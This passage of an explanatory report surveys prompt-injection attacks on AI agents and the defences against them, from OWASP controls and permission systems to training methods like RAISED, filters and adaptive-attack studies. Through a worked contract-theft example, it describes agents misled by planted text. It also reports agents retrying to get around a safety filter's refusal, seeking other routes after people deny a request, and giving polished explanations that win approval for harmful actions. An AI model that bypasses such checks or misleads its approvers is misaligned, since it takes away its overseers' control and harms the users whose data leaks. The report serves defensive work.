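We can't tell from a low total which factor is small. With invented figures, if 5% of 10,000 attempts succeed, victims report 20% of the successes, and the classifier files half of those reports as injection, the total is 50 recorded incidents. The total is also 50 if 40% of 250 attempts succeed, victims report half of the successes, and the classifier files all of those reports correctly. The defense effect explains a low total by a small success rate, while each rival explanation attributes it to a different factor.

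Attacks may be rare. The surveys described earlier found few attacks on GitHub and very few attempts to extract secrets on the web. They counted attempts, so a filter that stops attacks at the last moment can't explain the low numbers. A reputation for strong defences might discourage attackers from trying, but it seems unlikely to have so large an effect. However, the surveys cover only public text, so they would miss an email sent to one company's assistant.

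Victims may also fail to notice or report attacks, since a hijacked agent can still finish the user's task, as GPT-5 usually did in INFUSE. A company also won't report a hijacked agent if it doesn't know the agent exists. Keren Katz, a co-lead of the agentic list who also works for a security vendor, said in OWASP's announcement that companies face attacks "often without realizing that agents are running in their environments".

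Under-reporting and effective defenses both make the incident count understate the true danger, but they affect different companies. If defenses explain the gap, the companies with the best security should suffer the fewest successful attacks, whereas under-reporting should hide the most attacks at the companies with the weakest security, because they keep poor records.

Finally, classifiers may have filed injections under their consequences. A record of an agent leaking customer data looks like Sensitive Information Disclosure, and a record of one deleting files looks like Excessive Agency. Often nobody knows the original cause, as with the stolen publishing token at Cline. The 1,075 records without enough detail could contain more such cases. OWASP's treatment of its own agentic examples shows how easily this happens. If it happened here, some of the incidents that raised Excessive Agency's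 ranking may have begun as injections, which would change what the agreement on that entry means.

| Explanation | Factor that would be small | Data that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Defense effect | Success | Logs of blocked and successful attacks on similar products with strong and weak defences |
| Real rarity | Attempts | Counts of attacks on decoy agents placed in ordinary mailboxes and projects |
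| Under-reporting | Reports | Audits of complete agent logs at randomly chosen companies, compared with what they disclosed |
| Filing by consequence | Filing | A second reading of OWASP's records, with separate labels for cause and consequence |

All four explanations could be true together, but filing by consequence has the most direct support and is by far the easiest to test, because OWASP already holds the records. Human readers could check a random sample of 400 of the 6,639 incidents and mark whether each began with an injection, which would estimate the share to within about five percentage points. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents* already maps more than 7,000 public incidents to both OWASP lists, which would make a comparison easier, though its charts still use the 2025 numbers for the LLM list. If the share of hidden injections were large, it would show that the voters were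 right, even without the defense effect. If it were small, OWASP would need evidence from logs and decoys to show that defenses, and not a lack of attacks, had kept the count down.

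## The controls OWASP recommends and what each can stop

In its 2026 list for LLM applications, OWASP assumes that attackers will sometimes fool the model. According to Cyber Security News, OWASP advises developers to harden the software around the model to limit the damage a fooled model can do. When OWASP announced the list, Wilson called for "enforceable controls" around what AI systems can access, decide and do.

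A control is enforceable if it works even when the model ignores it. The instruction "always ask before deleting" isn't enforceable, because it is only more text in the context window. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) compared written instructions with an enforceable control on three models. The strongest instruction listed the tools each model could use and prohibited the rest, yet up to 37% of adversarial attempts still got through. No attempts got through when a proxy, a separate program between the model and its tools, hid the forbidden tools from the model. That result follows from the proxy's design, and it doesn't cover misuse of the tools the model can still see.

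OWASP's main recommendations fall into four groups: authenticating messages between agents, limiting privileges, asking people for approval, and checking actions at run time. The contract theft described earlier is a useful test of each. In it, a planted claim passes from a retrieval agent to an orchestrator and then to an acting agent, which sends a contract to an outside address.

### Authenticating messages between agents

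OWASP gives nine guidelines for ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication. Velida's *Preventing Insecure Inter-Agent Communication in AI Agents* quotes them and sketches code for an imagined health-tracking system with three agents.

The guidelines begin with mutual authentication, in which both sides of a connection prove their identity. Each side has a certificate that ties its name to a public key, and must prove that it holds the matching private key. When a browser connects to a bank, usually only the bank's server does this. RAND's *Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks* recommends mutual TLS, which adds two-way authentication to the protocol that encrypts website traffic.

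Encryption protects a message only in transit, so OWASP also recommends digital signatures, which stay attached to the message. The sending agent's software computes a hash of the message, a short value that changes if any character does, and signs it with the agent's private key. The receiver uses the matching public key to check who signed the message and whether anyone has changed it since.

An attacker could still record a genuine message and send it again later, which is called a replay. In Velida's example, the health adviser receives last month's sleep score and gives advice based on it. Timestamps and nonces (values a sender uses only once) prevent this. His code rejects messages more than five minutes old and stores each nonce for ten minutes, so a message is too old to pass by the time its nonce is deleted. But the signature must also cover the nonce and timestamp, or an attacker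 could attach new ones to an old message. Velida's sample code allows this because it signs only the content and the conversation's context.

The receiver also needs to know whose key it is checking. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI07* recommends registries that verify the agents they list, and signed cards, to expose impostors that copy another agent's description. But a signed card proves only who wrote the description, so a properly registered company could still attract work by exaggerating what its agent can do. In January 2026, Sotiropoulos said registries had strong support in standards but weak implementations.

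Other ASI07 guidelines call for rejecting outdated protocol versions and disguising the size and timing of messages, which an eavesdropper could use to guess what the agents are doing. Together, these measures address forged, altered, replayed and intercepted messages, but not harmful messages sent by a legitimate agent.

### A valid signature on a harmful message

Suppose the company has put all of these measures in place. The retrieval agent reads the planted document and reports that the renewal requires sending a copy of the contract to a certain outside address. The orchestrator's software checks the report before the model sees it:

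| Check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | Pass | The sender is the company's own retrieval agent |
| Registry | Pass | The company registered this agent |
| Hash | Pass | Nobody changed the report after the agent wrote it |
| Signature | Pass | The agent's software signed it with the correct key |
| Nonce and timestamp | Pass | The report is new |

The attacker never needs the private key. The planted text changes what the agent writes, and the agent's software signs whatever it writes. For any matching pair of keys and any message *m*,

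Verify(public key, *m*, Sign(private key, *m*)) = true

The equation holds for every *m*, so a valid signature proves who sent a message but not that acting on it is safe. Velida makes the same point with the example of a compromised data agent whose false health records pass every signature check. After an attack, though, signatures help investigators trace the false claim to the agent that introduced it.

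OWASP recommends that developers check messages for hidden or modified instructions and use "intent-diffing", which means comparing what a message asks for with the purpose of the original task. Intent-diffing should work when the two are very different, for example if a user asks for sleep records and the resulting message asks to delete them.

The contract theft is much harder to catch with intent-diffing, because the user asked about a renewal and the message describes a step in the renewal. Velida's own code checks only that a reply contains the expected type of data and isn't suspiciously large. He suggests also using embeddings to compare the meaning of the request and the reply, but a plausible lie about the renewal would look similar to the request. A language model could make a subtler comparison, but it would have to read text that the attacker influenced, which might fool it too.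 Strict comparison would also block legitimate changes of plan, such as the supplier asking for an order number. Velida reports no tests of intent-diffing, so its value against such attacks is unproven.

Giving the acting agent the user's original request and the source document might help more than checking the message's wording, since seeing the source prevented the errors in Wang and Mannby's tests. But the acting agent would then read outsiders' text directly, which splitting the work between agents was meant to prevent.

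### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Least privilege means giving each agent only the tools, data and permissions its task needs. LLM03:2026, Excessive Agency, describes what happens without it. The mail assistant would have excessive functionality if it could delete messages when its job is to draft replies. It would have excessive permissions if its search tool could open every employee's mailbox, and excessive autonomy if it could send contracts without anyone's approval.

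The usual permission check has a weakness that predates language models. Suppose many people use a program to process files, and the program also has permission to write to the company's billing records. A user who can't change those records names them as the place to save some output. The operating system checks only the program's permissions, so it lets the program overwrite the bills. A program that misuses its permissions in this way for someone who lacks them is called a confused deputy.

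Sotiropoulos gives an example involving agents under ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse. A coding assistant holds a powerful GitHub token. When it hands a task to a less privileged agent, the token leaks to that agent. An attacker who can send requests to the second agent then gets it to make a private project public. The remedy is to issue each credential for one task and one agent, so that handing over a task doesn't also hand over the assistant's full authority.

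Narrow credentials don't stop ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation, in which every action is within the agent's permissions. In another of Sotiropoulos's examples, an attacker leads an agent that clears out old records to treat current ones as old. The agent deletes them and emails their contents to an outsider with a mail tool it is allowed to use. To stop this, a policy has to check what the agent does with each tool and in what order, as well as which tools it has.

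### Progent and its approval rule

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that checks every tool call against a list of rules. A rule names a tool and can restrict the values passed to it, such as the recipient of a message. The program blocks any call that matches no rule. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more.

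In the paper's running example, the user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. At first the policy allows only a search for Alice's email. The tasks are to summarise recent mail and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service, so the policy must expand to include those tools. Once the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to allow messages only to that name. One recent email contains a planted request to forward the inbox to a stranger. The policy has no rule for sending email, so the program blocks the attempt.

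The planted text might also fool the model that writes the rules. Progent's answer is to treat expansions and reductions differently. Let *P* be the set of tool calls that the current policy allows and *P*′ the set under a proposed policy. If

*P*′ ⊆ *P*

then the change adds nothing, and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise someone has to approve it. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions, makes this comparison without a language model. The agent's powers can therefore shrink automatically but can't grow without approval.

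Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks with planted instructions. With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On another benchmark it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones.

But those results don't measure the approval rule, because the tests automatically approved every policy expansion to simulate a careless user. Attack success was low because the rule-writing model rarely proposed what the attacker wanted. Rejecting every expansion was safer, and having a person review the initial policy and each expansion brought attack success to zero. Only 6% of policy changes were expansions, so reviewing them would take far less work than approving every action.

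Progent can't stop an attack that changes only what the agent writes, such as a reviewing agent's verdict.

### Newer permission controls and what they cost

Developers of competing systems disagree about how much useful work Progent blocks. Shi and colleagues found that it maintained utility. *AGENTCAP* (2026), which presents a rival system, found that GPT-4o completed 59.6% of tasks under attack with Progent, compared with 73.6% without a defence. Progent's model-written rules often allowed only specific values, so they blocked legitimate calls that used others. But Muruaga's *Bounded Agents* (2026) compared Progent with a third system using hand-written rules and found that Progent preserved slightly more utility. The quality of the rules seems to matter more than the mechanism that enforces them.

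Muruaga's own system is designed for chains of agents. If *A*ᵢ is the set of actions open to the agent at step *i* and *R*ᵢ is the set its role calls for, then

*A*ᵢ = *A*ᵢ₋₁ ∩ *R*ᵢ

Each agent gets only the actions that its role needs and that the agent before it also had. Suppose the user allows the session to search files, save drafts and send mail. A retrieval agent whose role includes searching and deleting files would get only searching, because the user never allowed deletion. If an attacker hijacks that agent, it can't give the next agent permission to delete files or send mail.

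The system also forbids combinations of actions. For example, a rule could bar all agents from sending mail outside the company once any agent in the session has read a confidential file. This would stop the contract theft, even though different agents do the reading and the sending. It would also block the reply the user wanted to send to the supplier. A developer can make an exception for tasks that need both actions, but the system classifies actions by type and doesn't check the values passed to each tool, so an email to the wrong address might then get through unless another rule or an approval step caught it.

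Muruaga tested the system by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run, which measures what happens after an injection has worked. In AgentDojo, the success rate for data theft fell to zero from between 75% and 100%, depending on the type of task. For attacks that manipulated records or bookings, it fell from 90.5% to 12.1%. Eighteen of 609 attacks succeeded, and twelve of those created calendar events in tasks where the agent had a legitimate reason to create or change something. The system also doesn't carry its record of earlier actions into a new session, so an attacker can avoid the forbidden combination by spreading the theft over two sessions.

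The result of zero successful data thefts depends on a complete list of forbidden action combinations. On a separate benchmark of 544 data theft attempts, the full list blocked every one, but removing one pair of actions let 39.9% succeed.

| System and test | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | Cost in utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% | Little in its developers' test, 14 points under attack in AGENTCAP's |
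| *AGENTCAP*, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points without an attack |
| Muruaga, data theft with the attack call inserted | 75–100% | 0% | 8.6 points with simulated human approval, 13.9 without |

Muruaga measured utility with a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in ordinary AgentDojo runs.

A benchmark can report zero successful attacks while milder harm continues. *NOMOS* (2026) turns an organisation's written policies into checks on tool calls. In its banking tests, the attacker achieved the original goal in more than 44% of runs without the checks and in none with them. But some injected payments still went to payees the user already knew, so the user paid money by mistake even though the attacker gained nothing. In nine office tasks, one of the two models tested also carried out deletions the attacker had ordered.

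These controls add less when the model already resists the attack. *aiAuthZ* (2026) ran 20 banking trials on each of two 2026 models, and no attack succeeded even without protection. When there was no attack, a strict list of approved payees cut utility from 100% to 80% because it blocked a legitimate first payment to someone new. The list did stop seven tool calls that the attacker wanted and the models attempted. In *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), planning an agent's tools from the user's request cut attack success by about 93% in recorded runs of an older agent, but at least 15% of legitimate tasks needed a tool that the plan left out. A newer agent resisted all 20 attacks with no defence.

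Newer models still need limits. Those tests used fixed attacks that developers have known about for some time. Muruaga cites a contest in which people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. This appears to be the contest mentioned earlier, with more than 8,000 successful attacks, which would make the overall success rate about 3% per attempt. That is high for an agent that can move money, especially if the attacker can keep trying.

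### Asking a person to approve

Human approval might stop a contract from going to the wrong address, but only if the person reads the request, understands it and is willing to refuse.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people who didn't work in software. Each supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. One group had to approve every action. A second group saw only the actions a model had flagged, which included all seven. A third group first set its own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

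| How requests reached the person | Share of requests outside the task that people approved |
|---|---|
| Every action needed approval | 40% |
| A model flagged some actions | 46% |
| The person's own rules said to ask | 67% |

Writing their own rules didn't make people in the third group stricter. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left most decisions for later, and then usually approved the requests. Even counting blocked requests, they stopped fewer of the seven actions than the group that had to approve everything. All three groups felt about equally in control.

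The study probably overstates how readily people approve harmful actions. Some of the seven actions looked helpful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% of the first group approved. Excluding that call lowers the group's approval rate from 40% to 32%. Nothing real was at stake, and the assistant overstepped without an attacker's involvement. Yan also assigned some later participants only to the third group, which weakens comparisons with it. But each request described the action accurately and in plain language, which made careful review easier. The first group spent about eight seconds per decision.

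People who use agents all day face many more requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak human review contributed to 105. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't explain what the command would do (at least six involved both). A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine but authorises any code inside the script. The reports cover only failures, so they can't show how often approval prevents harm.

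Interviewers and designers can also mistake a long record of approvals for trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that people may repeatedly approve requests out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. It also notes that agents look for another route after someone denies a request. A refusal may therefore stop one command without stopping the agent from pursuing the same goal another way, so software should apply the refusal to the goal wherever it can.

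ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, adds that the agent's own account can mislead the approver. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that polished explanations have led people to approve harmful actions, though they don't name an incident. In the contract theft, the acting agent might describe its request as "Send renewal documents to the supplier's contracts office". It may only be repeating what the orchestrator told it. The user asked about the renewal, so they have little reason to object.

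A safer approval screen would take its contents from the tool call. It would show the full address, the attached file and whether the company has written to that address before, and it would clearly label the agent's explanation as the agent's. Muruaga's system also ties each approval to one exact action with one set of values, and the approval expires after one use. This prevents an agent from getting approval for one address and then using another, but it doesn't help if the person approves the wrong address.

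Asking less often may improve the answers. Muruaga's system calculates a score for each action,

*I* = *w*₁*r* + *w*₂*b* + *w*₃*s*

where *r* measures how hard the action is to undo, *b* how much it affects and *s* how sensitive the data is, each from 0 to 1. The weights *w* reflect the company's priorities, and the system asks a person only when *I* exceeds a set threshold. With invented weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, saving a draft about the contract might have *r* = 0, *b* = 0.1 and *s* = 0.9, for a score of 0.30. Sending the contract outside might have *r* = 1, *b* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.9, for a score of 0.82. A threshold of 0.6 would interrupt the user only for the second action.

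None of these studies measured how often ordinary users approve an action that a prompt injection caused. The zero in Progent's test shows what careful review can achieve, but Yan's 40% to 67% suggests that review is often less reliable in practice. A company that relies on approval as its last defence should assume that approval will often fail.

### The Agent Control Standard

Permission rules and approval requests need a point in the software where an action can be stopped before it happens. Each agent product currently provides its own, so a company that uses five products may have to write the same rule five times. The Agent Control Standard (ACS), launched in May 2026, is an attempt to agree on a common one. Its backers gave it to OWASP later that year, and OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* describes its purpose as making controls portable between agent products.

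The standard relies on hooks, which are points where the agent's software pauses and reports what is about to happen. The report goes to a separate program, the guardian, which returns a decision. In the contract theft, a hook would fire just before the acting agent sent its email. The guardian would receive the address, the attachment and the name of the mail tool, and could block the email because the address isn't in the supplier's record.

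A draft of version 0.1.0 of the Agent Control Standard defines 16 hooks for events such as the start of a session, a tool call, the tool's result, a change to stored memory and the start of a subagent. The guardian can allow the action, deny it, modify it, ask for approval or defer the decision. For example, it might modify an email by removing the attachment.

The standard also covers tracing, a record of what the agent did and what the guardian decided, in formats that security teams' existing tools can read. Each entry in a session's history contributes to a running hash:

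*h*ᵢ = Hash(*h*ᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Changing an old entry would change every later hash, so an investigator could detect the edit. The design also includes an inventory of the agent's models, tools and data sources.

A product can conform to the standard with much less than this. Only six of the 16 hooks are compulsory, and the hook for starting a subagent isn't among them. A conforming product might therefore not report when one agent hands work to another, unless the handoff is made through a tool call. Tracing, the inventory, digital signatures and labels showing where data came from are optional, as is including the content of each request in the hash. Without that content, the record can prove that the agent called its mail tool at a certain time but not what the email contained. Buyers should ask which parts of the standard a product supports.

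The standard specifies how the guardian communicates, but it doesn't supply good rules or make the guardian hard to fool. A guardian that checks an address against a fixed list will give the same answer whatever the email says, but one that asks a language model whether the email seems reasonable is itself vulnerable to prompt injection. The standard therefore has no attack success rate of its own. The results for Progent and similar systems are the best guide to what this kind of check can achieve with good rules. Muruaga's measurements suggest that speed isn't an obstacle, since his system decided in under a quarter of a millisecond in 99% of cases.

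The Agent Control Standard is also at an early stage. A roadmap in a copy of the project's README lists version 0.1 as a public preview, with a working sample guardian planned for version 1 and support for denying and modifying actions within MCP and A2A planned for version 3. Pillar Security's *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* describes hooks as already common in coding tools and agent frameworks, so developers may not need to build everything from scratch. Pillar helped write version 0.1.0. The project's coordinators work for Zenity, and one of them, Rock Lambros, also co-leads OWASP's LLM list. Pillar and Zenity both sell agent security, and a shared standard would make their products easier to install, though competitors can also use the specification for free.

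Microsoft has a separate project called the Agent Control Specification, with the same initials and much the same purpose. A security team writes a file that states its rules and where to apply them. The agent's own software loads the file and enforces the rules, whichever framework or programming language the developers used.

| | Agent Control Standard | Agent Control Specification |
|---|---|---|
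| Home | OWASP | Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit |
| What it standardises | Messages between an agent and a separate guardian | A policy file and how the agent's software applies it |
| Checkpoints | 16, six of them compulsory | 8 |
| Decisions | Allow, deny, modify, ask, defer | Allow, warn, deny, escalate |
| Session history | Part of the standard | The agent's software supplies it at each check |
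| Version | 0.1.0 draft | 0.3.1 beta |

Earlier actions matter in the contract theft because sending an email may be harmless until an agent in the same session has read a confidential file. Microsoft's checks can take that reading into account only if the agent's software passes them a record of it. If the acting agent runs as a separate program and has no record of what the retrieval agent read, the check will treat the message as an ordinary email to an unfamiliar address.

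Both projects can also inspect an agent's final answer, so a rule could hold every "accept" from a reviewing agent until a person has read the manuscript or the code.

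## Training models to resist injection, and filtering it out

Permission rules can't stop a reviewing agent from returning a false "accept", or a retrieval agent from repeating a planted claim in its summary, because neither involves a forbidden action. To prevent these failures, developers train models to ignore planted instructions and add filters that try to catch planted text before it does harm.

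### Teaching a model to rank instructions

In 2024 Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy, which ranks the developer's instructions highest, the user's next, and text from tools lowest. A model should follow a lower-ranked instruction if it fits with the higher-ranked ones and ignore it if it conflicts. The mail assistant could therefore shorten a reply at the user's request, but it would not promise a delivery date, because the developer ruled that out. A request for the contract in an incoming email ranks lowest, so the assistant should comply only if that serves what the user wanted.

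Wallace's team trained GPT-3.5 on generated examples of compatible and conflicting instructions. The model became much harder to hijack, even with kinds of attack that were not in the training data. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but OpenAI still tests whether its models follow the same ranking of instructions.

SecAlign, which Chen and colleagues published in 2025, trains a model on pairs of answers. Each example is a prompt that contains an injection, together with a good answer that does the user's task and a bad answer that obeys the injection. The training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), teaches the model to prefer the good answer. If training multiplies the probability of the good answer by *g* and that of the bad answer by *b*, DPO tries to increase

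log *g* − log *b*

Suppose training halves the probability of the good answer and cuts the probability of the bad one to a hundredth of its previous value. With natural logarithms, the score is −0.7 + 4.6 = 3.9. This counts as a large improvement, although the model now gives the good answer less often. The lost probability has moved to other answers, which the DPO score doesn't include.

Dhouib and colleagues measured this kind of drift on Gemma-4-12B, a small open model from Google. They compared each trained version's predictions with the original model's on 500 ordinary questions with no attack. DPO moved the predictions 29 times further than the team's own method did, and ordinary fine-tuning, in which a model copies example answers, moved them 44 times further. The team does not claim that drift alone makes a model worse at its work. More visibly, some models trained this way stop acting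 on legitimate instructions in tool results, as in the stalled password change described earlier.

### How AgentDojo tests an agent

Researchers have tested most of these defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates an office workspace, a bank, a travel service and a chat service, each with working tools. The original version has 97 user tasks. Each attack case pairs a user task with an attacker's goal, such as leaking information, and places the attacker's text in data that a tool will return during the task.

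After each AgentDojo run, a program inspects the simulated environment. If the user asked to pay a bill and the attacker wanted a transfer, the program checks the account for both payments. AgentDojo therefore doesn't rely on a judge model, which can miss successful attacks, as INFUSE's did. The benchmark reports utility without an attack, utility under attack and attack success rate.

Scores from 2024 are a poor guide to current models. Shi and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 39.9% for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, without a defence. In 2026, Dhouib and colleagues measured 5.8% for Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from Alibaba, but 39.5% for Gemma-4-12B. Some small models are still about as easy to hijack as GPT-4o was, so a newer model isn't necessarily more resistant.

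AgentDojo's attack texts have been public since 2024. A developer may have trained a model on them or on similar texts, in which case a low score partly reflects familiarity. Older tests can also become too easy to be informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) drops two of the company's earlier injection tests because recent models score almost perfectly on them.

AgentDyn, a 2026 benchmark, has longer tasks in shopping, GitHub and daily life. Some require the agent to follow instructions from third parties, so a model that ignores everything in tool results will fail them. Gemma completed 84.5% of the tasks in AgentDojo and 61.7% in AgentDyn. Attacks on it succeeded more often in AgentDyn, 53.4% of the time.

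### RAISED: copying the undisturbed model

A model usually behaves well when its input contains no injected instructions. RAISED, a method Dhouib and colleagues published in October 2026, trains the model to behave the same way when an injection is present.

A frozen copy of the model first generates the training material. It creates a small simulated environment with tools, a user request and a program that checks for success, then tries to complete the request. The researchers steer it towards tasks in which a tool result contains legitimate instructions for the agent. In a separate call, the frozen model writes injections for some of the tool results without seeing the user's request.

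A second copy, the student, then reads the same runs, sometimes clean and sometimes with the injections. Either way, it has to predict the next token as the frozen copy did when it read the clean version. Training reduces the distance

*D* = Σ *q* log(*q*/*p*)

where *q* is the probability that the frozen copy gave each possible token and *p* is the probability that the student gives it. The sum runs over the possible tokens.

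As a simplified example, suppose the frozen copy reads a supplier's email and has a 95% chance of saving a draft and a 5% chance of doing anything else. The student reads the same email with planted text and has a 40% chance of saving the draft. The distance is then 0.95 log(0.95/0.40) + 0.05 log(0.05/0.60), or about 0.70. If training raises the 40% to 94%, the distance falls to about 0.001. Unlike DPO, this measure penalises any change in the student's behaviour, including becoming less likely to give the good answer.

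The team compared RAISED with SecAlign++, a newer version of SecAlign in which the model writes its own good answers, and with several methods that need no training. One of these, spotlighting, marks untrusted text in the prompt. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model and defence | AgentDojo utility | AgentDojo utility under attack | AgentDojo attack success | AgentDyn utility | AgentDyn attack success |
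|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, none | 84.5 | 64.0 | 39.5 | 61.7 | 53.4 |
| Gemma, Spotlighting | 80.4 | 55.8 | 43.9 | 61.7 | 54.6 |
| Gemma, SecAlign++ | 77.3 | 74.8 | 1.1 | 45.6 | 1.0 |
| Gemma, RAISED | 83.5 | 80.5 | 1.0 | 60.0 | 1.6 |
| Nemotron, none | 48.5 | 39.9 | 11.7 | 25.0 | 17.6 |
| Nemotron, SecAlign++ | 50.2 | 47.7 | 4.0 | 22.2 | 7.8 |
| Nemotron, RAISED | 50.2 | 46.4 | 0.5 | 25.0 | 1.9 |
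| Qwen, none | 88.7 | 80.0 | 5.8 | 66.7 | 4.2 |
| Qwen, Spotlighting | 89.7 | 85.4 | 0.9 | 73.3 | 0.5 |
| Qwen, SecAlign++ | 88.7 | 84.2 | 1.9 | 70.0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen, RAISED | 87.3 | 84.1 | 0.9 | 68.3 | 0.1 |

RAISED does best on Gemma, where it is about as secure as SecAlign++ and keeps much more utility. On Nemotron, an open model from Nvidia, the two methods keep about the same utility on AgentDojo, though RAISED stops more attacks. On Qwen, SecAlign++ keeps slightly more utility, and Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text and needs no training, matches RAISED's attack success rate on AgentDojo. Spotlighting didn't help Gemma, so marking untrusted text may help only a model that is already good at acting on the marks.

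The team didn't train SecAlign++ longer because doing so made the model much worse at programming. Doubling its training on Nemotron cut AgentDojo attack success from 4.0% to 0.7%, but the model's score on a test of short Python programs fell from 64.6% to 13.4%. A developer who measured only the attack success rate would have missed that loss.

Further experiments tested the effects of the training method and the training data separately. With the same outside data, Gemma's utility on AgentDyn was 17.5% after ordinary fine-tuning, 48.6% after DPO and 55.5% after RAISED's method. Using the model's own scenarios with RAISED's method raised utility to 60.0%. Most of that gain disappeared when the researchers stopped steering the scenarios towards legitimate instructions in tool results, which suggests that a model needs training in following good instructions as well as resisting bad ones.

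RAISED also preserves the original model's mistakes. If the undisturbed model would send the contract to the wrong Anna, the trained one will too. The largest model in the study has 30 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models.

### Filters and false alarms

A filter is a classifier, often a small language model, that labels text as safe or suspicious. It can scan tool results before they reach the main model, or check the main model's output and proposed actions.

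Dhouib and colleagues tested PromptGuard 2, a filter from Meta, in front of Gemma. On AgentDojo, it cut attack success from 39.5% to 16.1%, but it also cut utility under attack from 64.0% to 42.9%, probably because blocking an email removes the facts the agent needed along with the attack. An attacker who only wants to disrupt the user's work could exploit this by planting text that sets off the filter.

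PromptGuard 2 did not reduce Gemma's utility on clean AgentDojo tasks. This is mildly encouraging, but the 97 tasks contain too little text to reveal a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand. Even a rate that low matters a lot when attacks are rare.

Suppose the mail assistant reads 100,000 messages, and 10 of them contain injections. The filter can be sensitive, catching 90% of attacks and wrongly flagging 1% of legitimate messages, or cautious, catching 60% and wrongly flagging 0.01%.

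| Setting | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 9 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Cautious | 6 | 4 | 10 | 37.5% |

In general, if *b* is the share of messages that contain an attack, *c* the share of attacks that the filter catches and *f* its false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

*cb* / (*cb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

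When *b* is tiny, the false alarms in the second term of the denominator far outnumber the real ones. If one message in ten were an attack, 91% of the sensitive filter's alarms would be real. Benchmarks contain many attacks, so the share of correct alarms on a benchmark is a poor guide to the share in a mailbox that receives few attacks.

Real base rates can be far lower than in this example. Nakibly and Babo found 43 attacks in 142.7 million items on GitHub. The sensitive filter would catch about 39 of them and wrongly flag 1.4 million other items. Their search covered only hidden text, but even if there were ten times as many attacks, the filter would raise about 3,700 false alarms for every attack it caught. In their own first pass, a language model also marked far too many items as attacks, though on a smaller scale.

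The harm from a false alarm depends on what the filter does with flagged messages. If it deletes them, the sensitive setting loses a thousand legitimate emails. If it asks the user about each one, the user will learn that the alarms are almost always wrong and will probably start approving the messages by habit.

A filter placed after the model has fewer items to judge, because an agent's risky actions are far fewer than the messages it reads. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has a filter called Auto-review, which uses another model to check certain commands before they run outside a restricted area. If it blocks a command, it tells the agent not to attempt anything similar. When OpenAI tested what agents do after such a refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 5% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, mostly by retrying similar commands, while GPT-6 Astra never did. The test involved no injection,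 but an agent that retries after a refusal gives the filter another chance to make a mistake.

### *The Attacker Moves Second*

The results for RAISED, SecAlign++ and PromptGuard 2 above all come from static attacks. A year before RAISED appeared, Nasr and colleagues had shown how misleading such results can be. They ran adaptive attacks on twelve defences of four types:

| Type | Intended effect | Defences |
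|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Extra text or marks keep the model on the user's task | Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching, RPO |
| Training | The model learns to resist the attack | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, Meta SecAlign |
| Filtering | A classifier catches the attack | Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor |
| Secret check | A test unknown to the attacker shows whether the model has changed course | Data Sentinel, MELON |

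Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences, although the original evaluations had mostly found rates near zero. No type of defence reliably resisted them. The earlier measurements may still be accurate, because they addressed a narrower question.

Meta SecAlign uses the SecAlign++ training method, which let through only about 1% of static attacks on Gemma in RAISED's tests. RAISED's similar score on Gemma therefore can't show that the method would withstand an attacker who had studied it.

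Dhouib and colleagues tested the defended models with PISmith, a program that learns from its successes to write better injections, but against most of them it had no successes to learn from. They rightly don't count this as evidence of security, since the failure may reflect a weak attacker as easily as a strong defence. They limit their claims to static attacks.

OpenAI now trains its models against an automated attacker, so the attacks improve as the models do. Some researchers no longer rely on the model's resistance and instead enforce limits outside the model, as the CaMeL system does. Others pay more attention to what skilled human attackers can do if allowed to keep trying.

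### A contest with 272,000 attempts

The contest mentioned earlier is the largest public test of that kind among the studies discussed here. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that it had 464 participants and 41 scenarios covering tool use, coding and operating a computer. Attackers aimed both to manipulate the agent and to keep the user from noticing.

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, at 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, at 8.5%. If the attempts were spread evenly over the 13 models, about a hundred succeeded even against Claude Opus 4.5.

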